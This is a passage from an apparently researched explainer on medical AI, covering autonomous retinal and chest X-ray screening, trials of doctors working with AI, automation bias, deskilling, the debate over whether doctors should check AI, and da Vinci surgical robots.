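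The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, and his colleagues published the main evidence in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites. Staff with no experience of eye photography took the photographs after about four hours of training. For comparison, specialists at a reading center in Wisconsin graded more detailed images of the same eyes. For the 819 people with complete results, the software had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the company had agreed with the FDA.

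Missing about one case in eight is tolerable, even for a system that works alone, because the disease usually worsens slowly and the patient should have another test a year later. The FDA's authorization excludes patients for whom this reasoning fails, including pregnant women, in whom the disease can advance quickly, people with symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters, and anyone who has had eye surgery or laser treatment. The software doesn't look for glaucoma or tumors, so patients still need a full eye examination from time to time.

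The third answer, that the photographs aren't good enough, is an *abstention*. It protects patients from guesses, but those who get no result still need follow-up. In the trial, the software could give a result for 96% of participants. A similar Google system had more trouble in Thai clinics, where it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images, often because nurses had taken them in rooms that were not dark enough (Beede et al., 2020, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*). Some patients then had to travel to a specialist even though a nurse could see nothing wrong with the photograph.

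Few American clinics adopted the technology quickly. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Wu and colleagues counted only about 15,000 insurance claims for it by mid-2023. More than 30 million Americans have diabetes, and most should have their eyes checked every year or two. Payment was part of the reason for the slow adoption (see "Licences, device approval, liability and payment").

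Where clinics use the software, it mostly reaches people who were not seeing an eye doctor. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to have the AI test during an ordinary diabetes appointment or to be referred to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group had the test, but only 22% of the second group saw an eye doctor. The software probably creates work for eye doctors, because it finds patients who need them.

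### Chest X-rays that software signs off

Chest X-rays make up about 40% of all diagnostic imaging, and many of them show nothing wrong. In 2022, ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports only the X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. The rest go to a radiologist, including many that are normal.

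Before the software works alone at a hospital, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's old X-rays to see what share it could safely clear. The software then reports new X-rays while people check each report.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals and compared its results with the joint opinion of three chest radiologists. It caught 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays and missed one of the 617 critical ones. The hospitals' original reports mentioned an abnormality in 72.3% of the abnormal cases and 93.5% of the critical ones. Some of that gap must come from radiologists deliberately leaving out trivial findings, but that is a weaker explanation for the critical cases.

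Because of this caution, the software cleared only 120 X-rays, 28% of the normal ones and 7.8% of the total. A radiologist would still have read the rest.

Plesner's group then measured the trade-off with another program. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the group used X-rays from 1,961 patients, 37% of which showed nothing medically important. The table applies the results to 1,000 X-rays from the same hospitals.

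| Sensitivity the hospital chooses | X-rays correctly cleared | X-rays wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 91 | Fewer than 1 |
| 99.0% | 175 | 6 |
| 98.0% | 196 | 13 |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99% almost doubles the work saved but adds about six missed abnormalities. Lowering it further to 98% doubles the misses and saves only 21 more readings.

The number of misses also doesn't show how serious they were. When the researchers set the software to miss the same share of abnormal X-rays as radiologists had in their original reports, its critical misses amounted to 2.2% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists. The radiologists' misses were more often trivial.

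#### Results depend on who is having the X-ray

The share of X-rays that software can clear varies widely between settings. The studies below did not all test the same program, and the last column includes only X-rays that were actually normal.

| Setting | X-rays | Sensitivity | Share of all X-rays correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 99.1% | 8% |
| Dutch hospitals, cautious threshold | 1,670 | 95% | 15% |
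| Finnish primary care | 9,579 | 99.8% | 18% |
| Visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 96.2% | 71% |

The Finnish figures come from a study that Oxipit publicized, and the Dutch ones from *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, by Schalekamp and colleagues. Few hospital X-rays are clearly normal because the patients are older and sicker than visa applicants, who are mostly young and well. According to an Oxipit case study, ChestLink reports about 80% of X-rays on its own at one clinic that uses it for job health checks.

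The Emirati figures come from *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 11 studies and concluded that such systems are ready for clinical practice. Its estimate that software could sort an average of 42% of X-rays on its own is too high, because the figures it used for the Danish study (28%) and the Dutch one (53%) are shares of the normal X-rays, not of all X-rays.

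Two of the three largest studies in the review also look odd. In a Moscow study by members of the same team, 45% of routine-check X-rays counted as abnormal, and the software raised no false alarms among 575,549. The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted every X-ray the software held back as abnormal. In an Indian study of about a million X-rays, only 0.3% were abnormal, and the software missed a third of those. In the Emirati study, which is more believable, the software cleared about 936,000 X-rays, of which 749, or one in 1,250, were abnormal.

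Uptake is small so far. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has adopted ChestLink, and a Norwegian hospital trust announced a pilot in June 2025. The Swedish imaging company Sectra (2026) agreed to buy Oxipit in March and expected no material effect on its own sales or profit that year, which suggests that autonomous reporting is still a minor business. Autonomous reporting isn't yet legal in the UK, where radiation rules require a human to sign each report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*).

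### Why one good classifier does not replace a reader

#### Accuracy at a new hospital

A classifier learns whatever separates the sick from the healthy in its training images, which may have little to do with disease. Zech and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, using a network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. A network could identify an X-ray's source more than 99.9% of the time, perhaps from details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the corner. It could then use the source to predict pneumonia without using any information from the lungs.

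The researchers measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect program would give 1. The AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.82 on X-rays from a third place, in Indiana.

Engineers now reduce this problem by training on images from many hospitals, as ScreenPoint did, but a hospital's scanners or patients can still differ from those in the training data. Accuracy can also fall at a single hospital over time, for instance when it buys a new machine. Nash and colleagues pointed out that autonomous reporting removes the usual way of noticing this, because no radiologist is reading the same X-rays and disagreeing with the software.

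#### Few findings per tool

A radiologist who reads a scan for kidney stones will also report an unexpected lump in the pancreas, but a program trained to find stones can't. Developers have responded with tools that cover many findings, but their accuracy varies by finding. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* reports an outside test of ChestEye, another Oxipit product, on X-rays from 1,470 patients, nearly all of them outpatients. The software detected 65% of cases of fluid around the lung, 55% of nodules and 25% of enlarged hearts. It correctly identified most normal X-rays but also classified 93 of the 263 abnormal ones as normal, a miss rate of 35%. ChestLink's miss rate is below 1%, partly because it answers only one question and uses a threshold that favors caution.

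Even a correct "normal" result may not give the doctor enough information. Nash and colleagues gave the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss who may need a CT scan (a more detailed X-ray scan) whatever the chest X-ray shows. There is also no agreed definition of "normal". Healed scars or signs of an old operation might count as normal for an 80-year-old but not for a 25-year-old.

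#### Scans that the studies left out

Researchers usually exclude the images that are hardest to handle. The Dutch study excluded 410 of the hospitals' 2,080 chest X-rays, about a fifth, because they were of children, incomplete or taken at the bedside. Bedside X-rays come from patients too ill to stand, and they are often blurred or crossed by tubes and wires. The Danish study of ChestLink used only the standard view, taken with the X-rays passing from back to front. In the Danish mammogram study, about 5% of examinations lacked adequate image data. Someone still has to read these images, and a department that keeps a radiologist on duty for them saves less than you would expect from the accuracy figures. Radiologists also do biopsies and advise other doctors. "Why the demand for clinicians has not fallen" covers what has happened to employment.

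### General image models

Classifiers answer questions that their developers chose. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, accept any image and any question, so in principle one model could look for everything on every kind of scan. In the autumn of 2025 they were still well behind specialists. Datta and colleagues tested several of them on 50 difficult cases in *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025). Board-certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Within about two months Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51%, passing the trainees. Today's models are several releases newer, so the 30% score is poor evidence that radiologists' jobs are safe.

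Better models solve the problem of narrow tools sooner than they remove the need for evidence about each finding. To be 95% sure that a program misses fewer than 1% of collapsed lungs, researchers need about 300 X-rays of collapsed lungs with no misses. The ChestEye test had one. In August 2026, Queen Victoria Hospital in England introduced a tool that can identify up to 124 findings, which it describes as decision support (Queen Victoria Hospital, 2026). Testing all 124 to that standard would take about 37,000 abnormal X-rays, many of them showing rare conditions, and a new version would need testing again. General models would need the same evidence for even more findings.

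Some cancers may also be invisible on the image. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared an older and a newer version of a commercial mammography program. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The researchers suggested that the accuracy of AI working alone may have reached a plateau. Similar scores from a few programs are weak evidence of a limit, though, and a model that compared a woman's mammograms over ten years might exceed it.

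Radiologists disagree about how much proof is enough. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* describes a December 2025 debate in which Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford said that autonomous reading would need zero invented findings, consistent results across all conditions and a clear legal framework. No radiologist meets the first requirement. Another speaker pointed out that pathologists don't recheck a machine's white blood cell count. That comparison is a good one, but a laboratory can test its counter every morning on a sample of known value. The nearest equivalent for X-rays is Nash and colleagues' proposal that radiologists regularly read a random selection of the X-rays that the software has called normal.

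## Whether a doctor should check the AI

The usual compromise is that the AI advises and a doctor decides, in the hope that the two together will do better than either alone. In 2009, Charles Friedman proposed a weaker claim as the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, that a person using a computer does better than the same person without one. Whether the pair also beats the computer alone hardly mattered while computers were poor at diagnosis, but it matters now because AI often outscores doctors.

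### Four trials of doctors using AI

Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran the best-known test of the compromise in late 2023 and reported it in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They randomly assigned 50 US physicians, about half of them still in training, to diagnose written cases either with GPT-4 and their usual reference sources or with those sources alone. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The cases came from real patients but had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing who had used AI.

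Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, so the trial gave no good evidence that access to GPT-4 helped. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly.

The way the physicians used GPT-4 explains part of the result. The researchers had refined their instructions to it before the test, whereas 29 of the 50 physicians used LLMs less than once a month, if at all. Jonathan Chen, one of the researchers, told *The New York Times* that many physicians had treated the chatbot like a search engine and that only a fraction had pasted in the whole case. The scoring also favored the AI somewhat, because answers earned marks for each relevant finding and physicians in a hurry write down fewer of them.

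Many of the same researchers then tested treatment decisions in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. These decisions often have no single right answer. If a scan happens to show a two-centimeter lump in a patient's lung, the best plan might be an immediate biopsy for someone unlikely to come back, but only repeat scans for someone already dying of another disease. The 92 physicians worked through five cases, receiving the facts in stages. They scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

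Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but they also wrote longer answers, which tended to earn more marks. Adjusting for length cut the gain to 3.7 points. They also took about two minutes longer per case. Wrong answers lost no marks, although potential harm, rated separately, differed little between the groups.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to fix the problem by designing the collaboration in advance. They reused the cases and scoring from the 2023 trial but wrote the instructions for GPT-4 themselves. The clinician and the AI each analyzed the case, and the AI then listed their agreements and disagreements in a table, with a short criticism of each diagnosis. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 answered first and could then revise.

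Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis. The AI alone averaged 87%. The 75% is the trial's only measure of clinicians without AI, since no group worked without it throughout. Seeing the AI's analysis raised clinicians' marks for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

The order also changed the AI's output. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received the clinician's answer first, and 3% of the time when it had not. A second opinion is less useful if it comes from someone who has read the first, and that seems to apply to software too. Hospitals could easily avoid this problem by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

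The most recent of the four trials tested Prof. Valmed, a commercial LLM that European regulators have certified for medical use. Researchers in Germany and Norway tried it with 82 physicians, only about a quarter of them rheumatologists, on three rare rheumatic diseases. Physicians using it took an average of 94 seconds per case instead of 206, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). Their first choice was right 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% for those without it. Prof. Valmed alone also scored 33.3%, so physicians had little to learn from it. Using it raised their average confidence from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%.

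| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, 92 physicians | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis with a designed workflow, 70 clinicians | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Rheumatology, 82 physicians | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Doctors with AI did not beat the AI alone in any of these trials, but they did much worse only in the 2023 trial. The later gaps are small enough to be due to chance. A doctor who uses the AI properly probably scores about the same as the AI. That weakens the cost argument for the compromise, because a hospital would be paying a doctor without improving accuracy. The trials are much weaker evidence about safety, because a few hundred written cases can't show whether a doctor would stop the one suggestion in a thousand that would kill a patient.

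### Accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when it is wrong. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes an experiment by Ihsan Qazi and his colleagues in Lahore, Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. Half the physicians received accurate suggestions for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put mistakes in three of the suggestions. One patient had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

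Physicians with accurate advice scored 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. If the mistakes affected only the three of the six cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points. No current medical AI is wrong half the time, so the experiment mainly suggests how strongly bad advice influences doctors when they receive it. Doctors might well be less alert to errors from a system that is wrong once in fifty cases.

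Showing clinicians the AI's reasons may not stop them from following its mistakes. In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues, 457 US clinicians judged cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the AI had used did little to restore their accuracy.

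Michelle Mello has asked whether it is fair to rely on doctors to check AI. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician and author Robert Wachter recalled her example of an AI that is right 20 times in a row and then makes a serious mistake, for which the doctor is sued. After 20 correct answers, the doctor comes to see checking as a waste of time.

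Clinicians also make the opposite error and ignore good advice. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers fully followed fewer than a fifth of the AI's red alerts, though reviewers thought nearly all of the advice was sound. Older software has had the same problem for decades. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts in prescribing systems. Many of these overrides were reasonable because the alerts were irrelevant to the patient, but clinicians who get used to dismissing irrelevant alerts may also dismiss important ones.

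In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and his colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The clinical history improved the radiologists' readings on average, but the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and made the readings worse when it was unsure.

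The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combined the evidence correctly. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own impression. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both were based on the same image.

An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia, so the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The AI flags the X-ray, and its flags are eight times as common in patients with pneumonia. If the flag were independent evidence, the radiologist could multiply again:

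$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 8 = \frac{32}{9}$$

That is a probability of 78%. But the AI is probably reacting to the same shadow. Among patients who have the shadow, its flags might be only twice as common in those with pneumonia as in those without it. The odds are then 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. A radiologist who ignores the AI stays at 31%, and one who counts the shadow twice reaches 78%. Nobody can do this calculation reliably in their head, especially without knowing how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. Agarwal and his colleagues concluded that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to the radiologist or to the AI than to both.

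### When checking does more harm than good

Whether a check helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let $e$ be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the doctor corrects, and $w$ the share of right answers that the doctor changes to wrong ones. Checking reduces the number of errors only if

$$e \times c > (1 - e) \times w$$

Suppose the doctor corrects half of the AI's mistakes and changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, the doctor corrects 50 and introduces 27 new errors, so the check prevents 23 errors overall. If the AI improves until it is wrong in only 20 cases, the same doctor corrects 10 and introduces 29, so the check adds 19 errors overall.

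*Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) reports an interview in which Emanuel, with this effect in mind, gave the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A doctor who caught half of that AI's mistakes would improve its accuracy only if they wrongly changed fewer than about one in 2,000 of its right answers, and few people are that careful.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on numbers that vary widely between tasks. Software that clears only the most obviously normal chest X-rays may already be near 99.9%. No system is close to that in open-ended diagnosis, where AMIE ranked the right condition first for only 56% of the real patients in Boston. The inequality also treats all errors as equally serious. A doctor who wrongly changes three trivial answers but stops one fatal prescription has made care safer, and a clinic could ask the doctor to look only for dangerous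 mistakes.

A doctor can also check a selection of cases. The MASAI trial did something similar, using AI scores to choose which mammograms a second radiologist would read. Checking only some cases spares doctors from approving thousands of answers that are nearly always right, a task people do especially badly.

### Losing the skill to check

Doctors can catch the AI's mistakes only if they can do the task without it. Losing that ability after relying on a machine is called *deskilling*. The most discussed evidence is *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), a study in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find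 at least one adenoma.

Four Polish colonoscopy centers introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen at the end of 2021, after which the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors such as the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

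Nobody randomized the comparison between the two periods, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The centers did 795 colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, counting 734 with AI, and doctors miss more when they hurry. Doctors also found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations with AI, down from 28.4% before the AI arrived, although randomized trials have generally found that such software raises detection. Something other than lost skill probably lowered both rates. The gap between 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it would then be the ordinary benefit of using the AI.

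Deskilling is still plausible, just as many people stopped remembering phone numbers once their phones stored them. If the AI always works and is better than the doctor, losing the skill matters little, although Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can manage without AI during a power cut or cyberattack. Under the compromise, however, doctors need the skill every day to notice when the AI is wrong. Trainees who have used AI from the start may never acquire that skill.

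### The argument that doctors will make AI care worse

Emanuel, his colleague Abe Baker-Butler and the investors Vinod and Neal Khosla drew these threads together in the *JAMA* article. Their forecast for 2030, that AI alone will do some cognitive tasks better than doctors with or without AI, needs four claims:

1. AI alone does these tasks better than doctors alone.
2. When that is so, adding a doctor makes the result worse.
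3. AI can collect the facts from patients by itself.
4. Nothing else that doctors contribute outweighs the lost accuracy.

The authors' evidence that AI is better comes largely from tests such as AMIE's and Microsoft's. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they also cite a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset. One of their examples measured a result that mattered to real patients. In a 2023 randomized trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while those with standard care took more than 56. The trial had only 32 patients, and adjusting insulin is unusually easy to specify and check.

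*Six physician groups push back* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the AMA's John Whyte objected to the argument because some of the studies were simulations. Eric Topol similarly called the claim unproven. The authors concede that most of the evidence is simulated and that a few recent studies found doctors matching or beating AI, for instance on cases with unusual features. Emanuel says real-world studies are scarce because the lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment makes them hard to run. That may be true, but the evidence is still missing. The Khoslas also have money at stake, since Neal Khosla runs the virtual clinic Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

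On September 29, 2026, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a summit that AI could give a second opinion better informed than any doctor in the country. The next day, six large physician groups, including the AMA, said in a joint statement that describing AI as inherently better informed than physicians would "diminish physician expertise" and risk patients' trust. The groups emphasized physicians' training, judgment and responsibility. These are fair points about what doctors do, but they don't show whether doctors or AI are more often right.

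The evidence that a doctor makes the result worse comes mainly from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The *JAMA* article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. This is weaker evidence against involving a doctor, because a team that ties with the AI has not made the result worse.

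These averages depend on how the experimenters set people up to use AI. On the same six cases, the gap between doctors with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone shrank from 16 points to between 2 and 5 once Everett and colleagues had designed the workflow. The authors' comparison with chess gives the averages more support. Teams of people and computers beat computers for some years, but by 2017 the computers had overtaken the teams. If medicine goes the same way, better workflows will help only for a while. But a chess player and a computer see the same board, whereas a doctor can still learn things that nobody has typed in.

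The third claim concerns whether AI can learn those things for itself, and the two sides are closer here than the argument suggests. Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, criticized the article in "On Straw Men and Doormen". He cited the experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which chatbots gave members of the public much worse answers than they gave when they had the full case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler wrote a reply, which Wachter (2026) published in full in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They argued that the participants were describing somebody else's illness. They wrote that a person with the worst headache of their life would have said so, while a participant reading about one might type "bad headache".

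This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but the reply relies on evidence that also has faults. The specialists who rated AMIE's history-taking were judging text chats with actors, and the judges in Zeltzer and colleagues' study of visits knew which recommendations came from the AI. Calling Bean's experiment "just a bad study" is too harsh, since people with real illnesses also leave things out. Wachter himself expects AI to learn to pick out the important facts of a messy case. If he is right, the third claim will become true, and the remaining dispute will be about what else doctors are for.

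### Doormen

The doorman analogy comes from the advertising executive Rory Sutherland. Consultants hired to cut a hotel's costs define the doorman's job as opening the door, so the hotel replaces him with an automatic door. It then discovers that he also hailed taxis, recognized regular guests, kept out troublemakers and made the hotel feel expensive. The same mistake in medicine would be to define the doctor's job as making diagnoses and notice the rest of it only after abolishing the job. Wachter thinks the *JAMA* paper gives too little weight to what physicians bring beyond diagnosis and choosing treatment, though he says reasonable people can disagree about how much of medicine that is.

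Emanuel and Baker-Butler argue that, unlike keeping a doorman, keeping a doctor to check the AI can kill people. They point out that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million Americans a year, and that between 15% and 35% of older people living at home take drugs that specialists consider inappropriate for their age. They compare doctors assisted by AI to drivers with automatic safety features, who they say still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

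The reply is right that warmth and familiarity harm patients if they come with more errors. The 12 million figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how many of those errors an AI would have avoided or how many new ones it would have made. Waymo is a useful comparison mostly because its cars have driven many millions of miles among real people, and researchers could count the crashes. No medical AI has a record like that for general diagnosis. Until one does, the claim that keeping doctors involved leads to more deaths is a forecast, though a plausible one for some tasks.

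The reply doesn't mention that many of the doorman's extra duties don't require him to open the door. Similarly, a doctor could comfort patients, examine them and help them choose between treatments without checking each of the AI's diagnoses. The doorman argument is therefore a good reason to keep doctors, but a poor reason to make them review everything the AI does.

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two of the physicians who ran the 2023 trial, give a different reason in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they argue that a doctor must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because software cannot accept risk or answer for the outcome. They accept the evidence on accuracy, some of which they produced. But accountability doesn't always require a person to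 approve each decision. A laboratory director, for example, is accountable for thousands of blood counts that no one looked at. The argument is much stronger for choices that depend on what the patient values, such as whether to have another round of chemotherapy.

### What patients want

The value of the doctor's other work depends partly on what patients want. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Felix Busch and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 13,806 patients in 43 countries. Most (57.6%) had a favorable view of AI in health care, but 72.9% wanted physicians to lead the decisions, even if that made the results slightly less accurate. This is close to the trade that the *JAMA* paper argues patients should refuse. The respondents didn't have to say how much accuracy they would give up, though, and it is easy to accept "slightly"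 less in a questionnaire.

Americans are more willing to consult AI themselves than to have their doctor rely on it. In an April 2025 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, nearly two-thirds of adults considered AI-generated health information at least somewhat reliable, but about half were uncomfortable with clinicians using AI tools rather than relying on their experience alone. This may be because patients who ask a chatbot keep control of what happens next.

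People also judge the same advice differently depending on who they think wrote it. Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions, labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. Readers rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow them, when the label mentioned AI, even if it also mentioned a doctor. If real patients react the same way, adding a doctor could fail to reassure them, and accurate advice could do less good because patients ignore it.

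Emanuel accepts part of this problem. He told Southwick that people are a little more forgiving of "death by human than death by machine", so an AI may have to be much safer than doctors before the public accepts it. Experience with AI might soften that attitude. The patients who chatted with AMIE in Boston had a better opinion of AI afterward than before, although they had volunteered for the study and knew they would see a doctor within days. The surveys also ask people to choose between a doctor and an AI. Someone who can't get an appointment for six weeks is choosing between an AI now and a doctor later, and may take the AI without preferring it.

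## What surgical robots do and what trials show

The AI in the earlier sections gives advice or writes reports, but surgery also requires physical work. In almost all robotic surgery today, the robots are *teleoperated*, meaning that a surgeon controls their movements from a console. "Robots that operate without a surgeon's hands" covers the exceptions.

The most widely used surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the California company Intuitive. Intuitive (2026) reported that hospitals had 11,710 of them at the end of June 2026 and that da Vinci operations had grown by about 15% in a year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuitive Surgical Q3 2026* (2026) reports that surgeons now carry out more than 10,000 procedures a day on the company's machines. A surgeon controls the machine in each of those procedures, so the robot's popularity is not evidence that hospitals need fewer surgeons.

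### The surgeon at the console

The da Vinci refines keyhole surgery, or *laparoscopy*, the small-cut method described earlier for gallbladder removal. Ordinary keyhole instruments are straight, and most can't bend inside the body. They pivot where they pass through the skin, so the tip moves left when the hand moves right. In these operations, an assistant holds the camera, and the surgeon often works from a flat picture on a screen.

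A da Vinci operation goes like this:

1. The surgeon makes several cuts about a centimeter long, puts a short tube into each and inflates the abdomen with gas to make room.
2. Staff wheel a cart with four arms to the table and connect the arms to the tubes. One arm holds a camera with two lenses, and the others hold instruments.
3. The surgeon sits at a console a few meters away, looks into a viewer at a magnified three-dimensional picture, and grips two controllers.
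4. Sensors measure the position of the surgeon's hands many times a second. A computer works out how the motors must turn for the instrument tips to make the same movement.
5. The software shrinks the movement. At a setting of 3 to 1, moving a hand 3 centimeters moves the tip 1 centimeter. It also filters out hand tremor, which it can recognize because a tremor shakes about ten times a second, much faster than anyone moves on purpose.
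6. Foot pedals switch the controllers from the instruments to the camera, or turn on the electric current that seals blood vessels. An assistant at the table changes the instruments and clears blood and smoke.

The instruments have a joint near the tip that bends like a wrist, which makes stitching in a tight space much easier. *Minimally Invasive Surgery*, a June 2026 review, lists these instruments, the three-dimensional view, the tremor filter and a more comfortable posture for the surgeon among the robot's advantages, and longer operations among its drawbacks. Another drawback is that on most da Vinci models the surgeon can't feel how hard an instrument is pulling and has to judge it by eye. The newest model, the da Vinci 5, does have instruments that measure force.

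The computer only moves the instrument tip to where the surgeon's hands indicate, and it would not stop the surgeon from cutting the main bile duct by mistake. The robot does not reduce the number of staff needed, because the operation still requires a surgeon, an assistant, nurses and an anesthetist. It might help the surgeon operate better, particularly deep in the pelvis, where straight instruments are hardest to use. Most of the large trials have therefore been in surgery on the prostate, bladder and rectum.

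### Prostate and bladder removal, compared with open surgery

John Yaxley and colleagues ran the first large trial in prostate cancer, *Robot-assisted laparoscopic prostatectomy versus open radical retropubic prostatectomy* (2016), which randomly assigned 326 men in Brisbane, Australia, to have the prostate removed by robot or through an open cut. The main outcomes were urinary function, sexual function and cancer left at the edge of the removed tissue. After 12 weeks, urinary function averaged 82.5 out of 100 with the robot and 83.8 with open surgery, and sexual function averaged 38.9 with the robot and 35.0 with open surgery. Neither difference was statistically significant. Cancer reached the edge of the tissue in 15% of the robotic group and 10% of the open group, but the trial was too small to show whether the two methods were equally good at avoiding this.

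The clearest benefits were in recovery. The men who had robotic surgery lost about 0.4 liters of blood and went home after about a day and a half, compared with 1.3 liters and more than three days for the other men.

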